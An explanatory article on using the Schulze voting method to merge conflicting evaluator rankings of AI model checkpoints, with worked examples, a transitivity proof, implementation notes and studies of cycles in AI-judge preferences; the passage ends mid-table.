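# The Schulze method as a way to combine conflicting evaluator rankings of AI models

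## Why can a panel that ranks AI models end up going in a circle?

The Schulze method, or beatpath method, is a voting rule that combines voters' rankings of a set of options into one collective ranking. Software projects, political parties and student unions use it, mostly to elect people and settle internal votes. A panel of evaluators could also use it when they have tested several versions of an AI model and cannot agree on which is safest.

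### Who ranks AI models, and why they disagree

A developer usually has more than one version of a model to choose from. Training takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Teams create more checkpoints when they continue training a copy on different data, or with different methods for making it refuse dangerous requests. Someone must eventually choose which checkpoint to release or train further.

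Several kinds of evaluator can inform that choice. The developer's own safety team, an outside laboratory or a government institute may run tests. Human raters can read answers from each checkpoint and say which they prefer. An AI judge, a language model instructed to grade the output of other models, can do the same in much greater volume. Suppose each evaluator ranks the checkpoints. Together they form a panel that must produce a single result.

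Evaluators may rank checkpoints differently because some of them make errors or because they apply different standards. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write that the usual methods of training on human feedback treat conflicting judgements as noisy observations of one common truth. In many cases, though, people hold different views of good behaviour. If one team tests whether a checkpoint helps with cyberattacks and another tests whether it lies to its users, the checkpoint can do well on the first test and badly on the second without either team having made a mistake.

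Measurement error is easiest to see with AI judges, because anyone can ask the same judge the same question again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges rated each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating of that answer. The ratings also bunched together near the top of the scale, so even small changes in a rating mattered.

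The meaning of a combined ranking depends on why the evaluators disagree. If they are all measuring the same thing with some error, the combined ranking is an estimate, and more testing should improve it. If they care about different things, the combined ranking is a compromise, and more testing won't resolve their disagreement. A real panel probably has some of both, and nobody can tell from the rankings alone how much of each.

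### Rankings instead of scores

Evaluators often do not share a scale, which is a problem if the panel averages their scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 AI judges graded the same student essays in Portuguese on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, yet all the judges tracked human scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted the scale by up to 133 points. These judges graded essays rather than model checkpoints, but there is little reason to expect graders of checkpoints to be better matched.

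Harshness does no damage to an average if every evaluator scores every checkpoint, since a uniformly harsh evaluator marks them all down alike. It does damage when different evaluators score different checkpoints. A model that drew a lenient judge can then outrank one that drew a strict judge, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns. Differences in spread cause trouble even when everyone scores everything. Given the same five-point scale, one AI judge may use all five values and another only three, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). An invented panel of three, scoring two checkpoints out of 100, shows the effect:

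| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 72 | 70 |
| Evaluator 2 | 81 | 80 |
| Evaluator 3 | 30 | 60 |
| Average | 61 | 70 |

Two of the three evaluators put A ahead, but B wins the average by nine points because Evaluator 3 uses more of the scale. We can't tell from the scores whether Evaluator 3 found something alarming in A or always scores that way.

Statistical methods can correct some of this. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* sets out, treats a score as the result of the system's ability θ, the test item's difficulty δ, the rater's severity α, and a threshold τ for each step up the scale. The probability of a score k is proportional to the exponential of the sum of (θ − δ − α − τ) over the steps from 1 to k. With enough scores, a panel can estimate each rater's α and correct for it. Sunkavalli tested a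 simpler correction, which compares each judge with human scores on a small sample, and found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to achieve most of the error reduction possible with such a correction.

The Rasch model, however, has a single θ for each system, so it assumes that all the raters are grading the same quality. That assumption suits AI judges that share one set of instructions, but not a panel where one evaluator reports the percentage of dangerous requests a checkpoint refuses, another reports the hours a tester needed to break its safeguards, and a third grades its honesty.

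Rankings are the more natural input for a panel like that. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. No obvious formula converts baskets into seconds, but each event produces a first, second and third place, so one can treat it as a voter who ranks the athletes. Lanctot and colleagues propose evaluating AI systems the same way, with each task as a voter, so that no common scale is needed.

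A ballot is one evaluator's ranking of the checkpoints from best to worst, with ties allowed. Only the order counts, so an evaluator who numbers three checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 casts the same ballot as one who numbers them 1, 5 and 9.

However, a ballot doesn't record the size of the differences between checkpoints. The ballot ABC looks the same whether C is slightly worse than B or gives out working instructions for a nerve agent. It also doesn't show whether all three checkpoints are bad, which matters when the panel has to decide on a release. Ballots are still subject to measurement error, since an evaluator who can barely tell two checkpoints apart may rank them differently from one day to the next. Evaluators who have scores should keep them, because a panel can turn scores into a ballot but can't recover the scores from it.

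### The smallest circle

Take three evaluators and three checkpoints.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | A | B | C |
| Evaluator 2 | B | C | A |
| Evaluator 3 | C | A | B |

The obvious way to combine these ballots is to follow the majority on each pair. Evaluators 1 and 3 rank A above B, and Evaluator 2 disagrees. Voting theorists call this head-to-head comparison a link. The link from A to B has a support of 2, the number of evaluators who rank A above B, and an opposition of 1. B beats C by the same count, because Evaluators 1 and 2 rank B above C. These two results imply the order A, B, C, but C also beats A by 2 to 1, because Evaluators 2 and 3 rank C above A.

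The result is a majority cycle, in which most evaluators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever checkpoint the panel picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. Each evaluator's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the panel combines them. This is called Condorcet's paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

A circle can affect a panel's choice even if the panel doesn't notice it. Suppose the chair compares A with B first, and then the winner with C. A beats B but loses to C, so the panel chooses C. If the chair starts with B and C, B wins but then loses to A, so the panel chooses A. If the chair starts with C and A, C wins but then loses to B, so the panel chooses B. The checkpoint that enters last wins every time, so whoever sets the order of comparisons determines the result.

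One swap on one ballot would break this circle. If Evaluator 3 voted ACB instead of CAB, A would beat both B and C by 2 to 1. A checkpoint that beats every other one head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and when there is one, majority votes give the panel a clear first choice. In the pentathlon of Lanctot and colleagues, athlete C is the Condorcet winner because C beats each of the other two in most events, even though athletes A and C tie on first places.

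How worrying a circle is depends on why the evaluators differ. If the checkpoints have a true order of safety, that order contains no circle, so at least one of the three majorities must be wrong. But if the evaluators test for different dangers, all three majorities may accurately reflect the panel's preferences, and further testing won't remove the contradiction.

Any rule that always avoids circles has some other drawback. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) introduce AI researchers to a theorem about this in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who published the theorem in 1951, wanted a rule that accepts any combination of ballots and always returns a complete order without circles. If every voter prefers A to B, the collective order should rank A above B. The order of A and B should depend only on how the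 voters rank those two, not on what they think of C. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these demands are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on pairs compares A with B without using voters' opinions of C, and as a result it can produce circles. A voting rule that never produces circles and doesn't let one voter dictate the ranking must let voters' opinions of other checkpoints affect whether A ranks above B. The Schulze method does this with chains of comparisons that lead from A to B through other checkpoints.

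Majorities in larger panels can differ in size, and a rule can use those differences to break a circle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The margin of a link is its support minus its opposition, so the link from A to B has a margin of only 1. It seems reasonable to drop that link. This leaves the order BCA, which the Schulze method also produces.

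Other well-known rules produce different winners from the same 23 ballots. C wins under the Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Since each of the three checkpoints can win under some respectable rule, a panel has good reason to choose its rule before anyone sees the ballots, even if it expects circles to be rare.

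### Where the Schulze method comes from

Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997 to people interested in the mathematics of elections, who discussed it on a public mailing list. In June 2003 the developers of Debian, a free operating system, adopted it by 144 votes to 16. Debian's *Constitutional Amendment* (2003) contains the full counting procedure, which is still in Debian's constitution, under another of the method's names, Clone Proof SSD. Schulze later published the method in the academic journal *Social Choice and Welfare*, in *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and condorcet-consistent single-winner election method* (2011).

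Schulze's *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), which he keeps up to date, lists more than 200 organisations, with over four million members, that were using the method by October 2026. The list includes some AI projects, such as ONNX, an open format for moving AI models between software tools, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements on which a divided group might agree. The slides of ONNX's *Workshop 2020* (2020) confirm that the project chose the method to elect its steering committee, with one vote for each member company. Most of the listed organisations use the method to elect committees or settle internal votes, so their experience is better evidence of whether people can run it than of how well it ranks checkpoints.

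### An order without circles and an order without ties

A panel that asks for "a clear order" may want an order without circles or one without ties. The Schulze method guarantees that there are no circles, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A also ranks above C. But it doesn't rule out ties. Schulze defines the method's output as a strict partial order, which can leave two checkpoints level, together with a set of one or more potential winners.

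The Schulze method can remove a circle without picking a winner. With the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, the panel prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Because these majorities are equally strong, the method ties all three checkpoints. No other rule that treats all evaluators alike and all checkpoints alike can pick a winner here without using chance. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three ballots, so any argument for putting A first is just as good an argument for putting B first.

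To get a single winner from such ballots, the panel needs a tie-breaker from outside them. Debian gives one person a casting vote. ASO AC's *Schulze Method* describes a random tie-breaker that a council within ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, uses when it fills seats on ICANN's board. The council draws a ballot at random and follows its order of the tied candidates, drawing again if some are still tied. On the three ballots above, this would give each checkpoint a one-in-three chance of winning. A random draw may be a fair way to fill a board seat, but it gives a safety panel no new information about the checkpoints. A panel with time to spare would do better to report the tie and test the tied checkpoints again.

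## How does the Schulze method turn conflicting rankings into one order?

The Schulze method compares two checkpoints using both their direct head-to-head result and chains of head-to-head results that link them. To rank A and B, a panel finds the strongest chain from A to B and the strongest chain from B to A. The checkpoint that starts the stronger chain ranks higher.

### Paths and beatpath wins

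This section assumes that every evaluator ranks every checkpoint, without ties. N[A,B] is the support for the link from A to B. N[A,B] and N[B,A] add up to the size of the panel, so more support always means less opposition. The Schulze method allows several measures of a link's strength, such as its margin. On complete ballots, every measure that increases with support and decreases with opposition puts the links in the same order, so support alone is enough to compare them.

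A path from A to B is a sequence of checkpoints that starts with A, ends with B and contains no checkpoint twice. The direct link is the shortest path. A path is as strong as its weakest link, so a path through the checkpoints c₁, c₂, …, cₙ has

strength = min( N[c₁,c₂], N[c₂,c₃], …, N[cₙ₋₁,cₙ] )

Several paths usually lead from A to B. P[A,B] is the strength of the strongest one:

P[A,B] = max of the strengths of all paths from A to B

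A has a beatpath win over B when

P[A,B] > P[B,A]

The method ranks checkpoint A above checkpoint B exactly when A has a beatpath win over B. A checkpoint is a winner if no other checkpoint has a beatpath win over it.

The weakest link matters because a chain of reasoning is no better than its worst step. If the case for ranking D over A is that D beats B and B beats A, anyone who doubts that B beats A can reject the whole case, however clearly D beats B. Averaging the links would let one lopsided comparison make up for a step that most evaluators reject.

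### A panel of 21 evaluators

Schulze's first worked example has 21 voters and four options. Here they are 21 evaluators and four checkpoints:

| Number of evaluators | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 8 | ACDB |
| 2 | BADC |
| 4 | CDBA |
| 4 | DBAC |
| 3 | DCBA |

The panel first counts the support for every link. For instance, N[A,C] is 14 because the 8 evaluators who voted ACDB, the 2 who voted BADC and the 4 who voted DBAC all rank A above C. Each number below is the support for the row's checkpoint over the column's, and 11 or more is a majority.

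| Support | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 13 | – | 6 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 15 | – | 12 |
| D | 11 | 19 | 9 | – |

Every checkpoint loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, which is a majority cycle. A, C and D form another, because A beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

To compare A with B, the panel looks for paths made of majority wins, since a path with any other link has a strength of at most 10. A beats only C, so the path must go there first. From C it can go straight to B or pass through D:

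- A → C → B has links of 14 and 15, so its strength is 14.
- A → C → D → B has links of 14, 12 and 19, so its strength is 12.

P[A,B] is therefore 14. B beats only A, so the strongest path from B to A is the direct link, and P[B,A] is 13. A has a beatpath win over B by 14 to 13, even though 13 of the 21 evaluators rank B above A.

A longer path can be stronger than a shorter one, as the comparison of D with C shows. D → A → C has links of 11 and 14, so its strength is 11. D → B → A → C avoids D's narrow win over A, and its links are 19, 13 and 14, so its strength is 13. Only C beats D, so every path of majority wins from C to D ends with the C → D link and can't be stronger than that link's support of 12. D therefore has a beatpath win over C by 13 to 12.

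The same search for every pair gives the table of path strengths:

| Strongest path | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from A | – | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| from B | 13 | – | 13 | 12 |
| from C | 13 | 15 | – | 12 |
| from D | 13 | 19 | 13 | – |

We find the order by comparing each number with its mirror image across the diagonal. D has beatpath wins over A (13 to 12), B (19 to 12) and C (13 to 12). A has beatpath wins over B and C, both by 14 to 13, and C has one over B by 15 to 13. The collective order is therefore D, A, C, B.

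This order overrules two majorities, the 13 evaluators who prefer B to A and the 12 who prefer C to D. It keeps D above A, although only 11 evaluators rank them that way, because the path D → B → A has at least 13 evaluators behind each step. D's win over A is the weakest link in the circle of A, C and D, so the method doesn't always drop a circle's weakest link.

The order of A and B depends on C, as we would expect from Arrow's theorem. Without C, the only strong path from A to B disappears, so B ranks above A.

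The Schulze order puts D above C, although only nine evaluators do so. The argument for this is that any order with C above D must overrule at least one majority on the path D → B → A → C, and each of those majorities has at least 13 members. An order with D above C overrules a majority of 12. But this argument applies to only one pair at a time. The order A, C, D, B would overrule majorities of 13 and 11, slightly less than the 13 and 12 that the Schulze order overrules. A panel that mainly wants to overrule as few evaluators as possible could reasonably prefer that order.

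A path also doesn't represent one shared opinion. A different majority supports each step of D → B → A → C, and only the four evaluators who voted DBAC agree with the whole chain.

Four of the six beatpath wins in this example are by a margin of one evaluator. If one evaluator who voted DCBA had voted CDBA instead, the support for C over D would rise to 13, and A would share first place with D. The final order doesn't show how close these wins are, so a panel should publish the path strengths with it.

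### Why beatpath wins cannot form a circle

Take any three checkpoints X, Y and Z. Suppose that X has a beatpath win over Y, and Y has one over Z. Schulze proves that X must then have one over Z, a property called transitivity. The proof starts from this fact:

P[X,Z] ≥ min( P[X,Y], P[Y,Z] )

The strongest path from X to Y, followed by the strongest path from Y to Z, forms a route from X to Z. Its weakest link is the weaker of the two paths' weakest links. If the route visits a checkpoint twice, removing everything between the two visits leaves a shorter route whose weakest link is no weaker. So there is a path from X to Z at least as strong as the weaker of the two original paths.

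The same reasoning works for the three letters in any order, which gives two more inequalities:

P[Z,Y] ≥ min( P[Z,X], P[X,Y] )

P[Y,X] ≥ min( P[Y,Z], P[Z,X] )

There are now two cases. Suppose first that P[X,Y] is at least as large as P[Y,Z].

1. The smaller of P[X,Y] and P[Y,Z] is then P[Y,Z], so P[X,Z] ≥ P[Y,Z].
2. Y has a beatpath win over Z, so P[Y,Z] > P[Z,Y]. It follows that P[X,Y] > P[Z,Y] as well.
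3. The smaller of P[Z,X] and P[X,Y] is at most P[Z,Y]. Since P[X,Y] is larger than P[Z,Y], the smaller one must be P[Z,X]. So P[Z,X] ≤ P[Z,Y].
4. Together, P[Z,X] ≤ P[Z,Y] < P[Y,Z] ≤ P[X,Z].

Now suppose that P[X,Y] is smaller than P[Y,Z].

1. The smaller of the two is then P[X,Y], so P[X,Z] ≥ P[X,Y].
2. X has a beatpath win over Y, so P[X,Y] > P[Y,X]. It follows that P[Y,Z] > P[Y,X] as well.
3. The smaller of P[Y,Z] and P[Z,X] is at most P[Y,X]. Since P[Y,Z] is larger than P[Y,X], the smaller one must be P[Z,X]. So P[Z,X] ≤ P[Y,X].
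4. Together, P[Z,X] ≤ P[Y,X] < P[X,Y] ≤ P[X,Z].

In both cases P[X,Z] > P[Z,X], so X has a beatpath win over Z. Z can't complete a cycle by also having a beatpath win over X, because P[Z,X] would have to be larger than P[X,Z]. Longer cycles are also impossible, because transitivity shortens them one step at a time until they reach the same contradiction.

It follows that at least one checkpoint is unbeaten. A search can start at any checkpoint and keep moving to one that has a beatpath win over the current one, as long as such a checkpoint exists. The search can never return to an earlier checkpoint, because that would complete a circle. Since the number of checkpoints is finite, it must stop at one that no other beats.

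### What the proof leaves open

The proof establishes a strict partial order with at least one unbeaten checkpoint, but some pairs may be tied. In another of Schulze's examples, three of nine voters rank the candidates ABCD, two CBDA, two DABC and two DBCA. B beats C with a beatpath strength of 7 to 5, and D beats A by 6 to 5. The other four pairs tie at 5 to 5, so B and D are both unbeaten.

Two checkpoints can be level without sharing a place. In this example A is level with both B and C, but B ranks above C, and no ordinary list with shared places can represent that. Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2025), in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets*, describe the output as a weak order, which is a ranking with shared places, but Schulze's example shows that it can be less complete than that. Software for a panel should therefore report the beatpath wins pair by pair,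 because a numbered list may show an order that the ballots don't support. A pair can be level because two different links have equal strengths, or because the same link is the weakest one on the strongest paths in both directions. Schulze proves that a tie for first place is possible only if some links have equal strengths. Equal strengths are more likely in a small panel.

Schulze proves several other guarantees, and four of them matter for almost any panel:

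- A Condorcet winner always comes first, because every path back to it ends with a comparison that it wins.
- If every evaluator ranks X above Y, the collective order does too. An equally strong path from Y to X would need unanimous support at every step, and then each evaluator's own ballot would run in a circle.
- Raising X on a ballot, without changing the order of the others, never hurts X. It can only strengthen the links out of X and weaken the links into X.
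- Reversing every ballot reverses the order, because every path then runs backwards with the same strength. The 21 evaluators would get B, C, A, D.

Some voting rules lack the last guarantee. Schulze points out that an older rule, which picks the option whose worst defeat is mildest, can choose the same option from the original ballots and from the reversed ones. A panel using that rule to rank checkpoints by safety could name the same checkpoint the safest and, after reversing its ballots, the most dangerous.

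### Calculating the path strengths

Listing every path by hand is manageable with four checkpoints, but with ten, 109,601 paths lead from any one checkpoint to any other. According to *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024), the first reference programs for the Schulze method avoided listing them all by using the Floyd–Warshall algorithm. Programmers normally use this algorithm to find the shortest routes through a network, and it needs only a small change to find the strongest paths.

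The calculation starts with the support table, which holds the strengths of the direct links. It then takes each checkpoint in turn as a possible stopover. For every other pair, the program checks whether a route through the stopover is stronger than the best path so far:

```
for each checkpoint i (the stopover)
    for each checkpoint j other than i
        for each checkpoint k other than i and j
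            P[j,k] = max( P[j,k], min( P[j,i], P[i,k] ) )
```

With the 21 ballots, these entries change:

| Stopover | Changes |
|---|---|
| A | B to C rises from 6 to 13; B to D from 2 to 10; D to C from 9 to 11 |
| B | C to A rises from 7 to 13; D to A from 11 to 13; D to C from 11 to 13 |
| C | A to B rises from 8 to 14; A to D from 10 to 12; B to D from 10 to 12 |
| D | none |

The entry for D to C changes twice. With A as the stopover, the program finds the path D → A → C, which has a strength of 11. With B as the stopover, it combines the link from D to B, which has a strength of 19, with the entry for B to C. That entry is already 13 because of the earlier stopover at A, so the resulting path is D → B → A → C.

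A single pass through the stopovers is enough because, after each round, every table entry holds the strength of the best path that uses only the stopovers added so far. When the program adds a new stopover, the best path either avoids it or passes through it once. If it passes through, the parts before and after the new stopover use only earlier ones, so their strengths are already in the table.

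For m checkpoints, the program makes m × (m − 1) × (m − 2) checks, which is 24 for four checkpoints and 6,840 for twenty. The number of checks grows with the cube of the number of checkpoints, so doubling the checkpoints takes about eight times as much work. Filling in the support table takes additional work proportional to the number of evaluators times the square of the number of checkpoints.

Computation becomes a problem only when there are thousands of options. Csar and colleagues divided the work among many processors and found winners among up to 18,400 songs from Spotify's daily charts in minutes. A safety panel is unlikely to compare that many checkpoints, and testing them would cost far more than counting the ballots.

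Programming mistakes are a more realistic danger. Schulze warns that the loop over stopovers must be the outermost one, or a single pass may miss the strongest paths. *Incorrect implementations of the Floyd–Warshall algorithm give correct solutions after three repeats* (Hide, Kumabe and Maehara, 2019) calls the wrong loop order a common mistake.

With the 21 ballots, putting the stopovers in the innermost loop can produce a circular ranking. Suppose the program goes through the checkpoints in the order D, C, B, A. It reaches the pair D and C before it has found the path from B to C through A, so it gives P[D,C] as 11 instead of 13. C then seems to have a beatpath win over D by 12 to 11. But D still ranks above A and A above C, so the three form a circle, which the proof rules out for a correct calculation.

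The same faulty program gives the right answer if it goes through the checkpoints in the order A, B, C, D. A developer who tests it once, with the checkpoints listed alphabetically, would miss the error. A better test would count the same ballots with the checkpoints listed in several orders and check that the result stays the same.

Hide and colleagues prove that, for shortest-path problems, three passes always give the correct result even when the loop over stopovers is innermost. Two passes are enough in the 21-evaluator example, but putting the loops in the right order is simpler.

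*Machine Checked Properties of the Schulze Method* presents a software-checked proof that one program for the Schulze method always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. The proof covers every possible set of ballots, which testing cannot do.

### Checking a result without repeating the count

An outsider may want to check that one checkpoint really ranks above another, for example when a regulator reviews a developer's choice. Schulze describes a way to do this without recalculating all the path strengths. To show that X has a beatpath win over Y, the panel publishes three things:

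- a number s
- a path from X to Y on which every link has a support of at least s
- a division of all the checkpoints into two groups, one with Y and one with X, such that every link from Y's group to X's group has a support below s

Because of this path, P[X,Y] is at least s. Any path from Y back to X must cross from Y's group to X's group, and every such crossing is weaker than s, so P[Y,X] is below s.

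For D over C, the panel can publish s = 13, the path D → B → A → C and the groups {A, B, C} and {D}. The links on the path have supports of 19, 13 and 14. The links from {A, B, C} to D have supports of 10, 2 and 12. An outsider can confirm the result by checking these six numbers in the support table.

Those six numbers are enough to prove that D is the sole winner. The path from D visits every other checkpoint with a strength of at least 13, and no path back to D is stronger than 12.

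Transitivity makes it easy to check the rest of the order as well. Once an outsider has confirmed each pair of neighbours in D, A, C, B, the other three pairs follow:

| Beatpath win | Path | s | Groups | Strongest crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | D → B → A | 13 | {A, B, C} and {D} | 12 |
| A over C | A → C | 14 | {B, C} and {A, D} | 13 |
| C over B | C → B | 15 | {B} and {A, C, D} | 13 |

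The panel can use the path strengths to find the groups without a search. Y's group consists of Y and every checkpoint that Y can reach by a path of strength s or more.

This check assumes the support table is correct, so a panel that miscounted its ballots could still pass it. An outsider who has the ballots can recount them to check the table. *Schulze Voting as Evidence Carrying Computation* (Pattinson and Tiwari, 2017) describes a program that outputs every intermediate step along with the winners, so that outsiders can check a particular count without trusting the computer that ran it.

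## How often do judgements of AI models form cycles?

The Schulze method needs a ballot from every evaluator, and each ballot is a ranking, so it can't contain a cycle. But many AI judges compare two answers at a time and pick the better one, so a judge can pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Those choices are inconsistent, whereas a majority cycle can arise even when every evaluator is consistent.

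The Schulze method deals with majority cycles, but it can't resolve contradictions in a single judge's choices, because someone must turn those choices into a ranking before the method can use them. Researchers use the word "cycle" for both problems, so a panel should check what counts as a voter in a study before relying on its cycle rate.

### Judges that contradict themselves

AlpacaEval, a popular test of how well chat models follow instructions, normally has an AI judge compare each model with one fixed baseline model. The judge never compares the other models with each other, so its contradictions stay hidden. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took three models at a time and had the judge compare all three pairs on each instruction. AI judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the judge read each pair in both orders,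 twice per order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows the share of instructions on which the judge contradicted itself:

| Gaps in ability between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Large at the top, small at the bottom | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Small at the top, large at the bottom | 3.98% | 22.86% |
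| Both small | 8.45% | 20.87% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgements formed cycles most often when the three models being compared were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on more than a fifth of the instructions, however much the models differed in quality. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore only slightly more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't distinguish between the answers, so its judgements reflected biases such as position bias.

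The contradictions largely cancelled out over many instructions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole test, they found no cycles among 20 models. A few cycles appeared when the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order. The ranking still depended on which model served as the baseline. Comparing every pair of models and fitting one strength score per model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. An evaluator who uses an AI judge should likewise compare all pairs of checkpoints on many prompts instead of measuring each against one baseline.

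Newer judges also produce cycles. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave judges four answers to each question and had them compare all six pairs. Between 5% and 9% of the samples contained a cycle, with 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, although one passage of the paper puts the maximum at 6.7%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because four answers can form a cycle in more ways than three. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such samples. The rate also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, and more accurate judges weren't always more consistent.

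Consistency is also different from repeatability, as Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out. A judge that invents a random order each time never contradicts itself within a run, but its orders have nothing to do with each other. A judge that always gives the same circular answers is perfectly repeatable and never consistent. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models, from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, on deciding which homeless households and emergency patients most needed help. They measured consistency with a coefficient from 1940:

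ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number of circular triples)

A judge whose choices contain no circles has a ζ of 1. In a long list, at most about a quarter of all triples can be circular, and choosing at random produces about that share, so a ζ near 0 means that the judge is no more consistent than chance. The three models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, so roughly 2% to 5% of their triples were circular.

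Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings on all four datasets but was the least consistent judge on three of them. On the homeless families dataset, two runs with Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.93 but its consistency (ζ) was only 0.79, while Llama had a lower correlation of 0.88 and a higher ζ of 0.87. Choosing a judge only for repeatable rankings could therefore mean picking the least consistent one. Each run used a fresh random sample of 40% of the pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would reverse its choice on the same pair.

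### From contradictory choices to a ballot

The simplest way to prevent cycles is to replace pairwise choices with separate scores for each checkpoint. Sorting the scores always gives an order, possibly with ties. But AI judges tend to bunch their scores near the top of the scale, and side-by-side comparisons can reveal smaller differences, so researchers have looked for ways to remove cycles from pairwise choices.

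One approach is to delete the choices that cause circles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues draw a judge's choices as a graph, with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. Finding the smallest set of arrows to delete is a computationally hard problem in general, so they use a shortcut:

1. Move any answer that no remaining answer beats to the front of the order.
2. Move any answer that beats no remaining answer to the back.
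3. If there is no such answer, take the one with the most wins minus losses and place it next at the front.
4. When every answer has a place, delete each arrow that points from a later answer to an earlier one.

Each answer's score is its wins minus its losses among the arrows that remain. In the paper's example with five answers, the procedure deletes one of the ten arrows. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used these scores as rewards for training a model. The trained model scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a test made of difficult user prompts, compared with 52.0 with chess-style Elo ratings. That difference is within the margin of error, but across seven measures the new method had a better average rank, 1.3 compared with 3.0 for Elo.

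Deleting a pairwise preference to break a cycle works best when the cycle is part of a larger set of comparisons, because the other comparisons provide evidence about which preference is wrong. In a cycle of just three answers, each has one win and one loss, so the choice of which preference to delete is arbitrary. The method still returns a complete order, which looks the same as one backed by good evidence. In that case, the evaluator should rank all three as tied, which a ballot allows.

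Another approach, used by Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, is to combine the preference graphs of several AI judges, so that the other judges can outvote an error that only one of them makes. The combined preferences can still form a majority cycle, so the method then removes any cycles that remain. A group of small judges, including Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, outperformed the much larger Qwen2-72B.

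A single evaluator can reasonably merge several judges' choices into one ballot, as when a laboratory runs five AI judges. But if the panel merged all its evaluators this way, the Schulze method would have no separate ballots to count.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, instead discard evidence that looks unreliable. They reword each test prompt in several ways and have a judge compare the models' answers to every version, which produces a separate comparison graph for each version. They drop any graph whose share of cycles exceeds a set threshold and rank the models from the rest.

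This filter could throw away useful evidence in a safety test. Suppose three checkpoints respond badly to a request for dangerous chemistry. One gives a vague but correct method, another gives precise instructions with an error, and the third refuses but names the key ingredient. A judge's preferences might form a cycle because the answers really are hard to compare. Evaluators who filter prompts should therefore report how many they dropped and have a person read the dropped prompts.

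### Majority cycles among consistent voters

In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) looked for majority cycles in the scores that ten AI judges gave to answers from Arena-Hard. They divided 63 AI systems into nine groups of seven with similar ability, and 200 questions into blocks of five. Each combination of one group, one block and one judge formed an election, in which each question counted as one vote on the seven systems. A majority cycle appeared in 1,249 of the 3,600 elections (35%). The rate ranged from 22% in the weakest group to 41% in the third-weakest.

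Each question's vote came from the judge's scores, so no single vote could contain a cycle, and the cycles arose only when the votes were combined by majority. Because the voters were questions rather than judges, the result shows how often one judge's verdicts on five questions form a cycle, which may differ from how often the verdicts of ten judges would.

The design also makes cycles likely, because the systems are similar and each pair gets only five votes. If system A gives a better answer than system B on 60% of all possible prompts, B will still win a majority of five randomly chosen prompts 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 prompts 15% of the time. Each wrong majority can create a cycle that would not appear in a larger test.

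Circles can also arise because the voters care about different things. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated metrics such as accuracy and speed as voters. They used results from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models with 57 subjects. On formal logic, three of the metrics ranked three models like this:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
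| Time per answer | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

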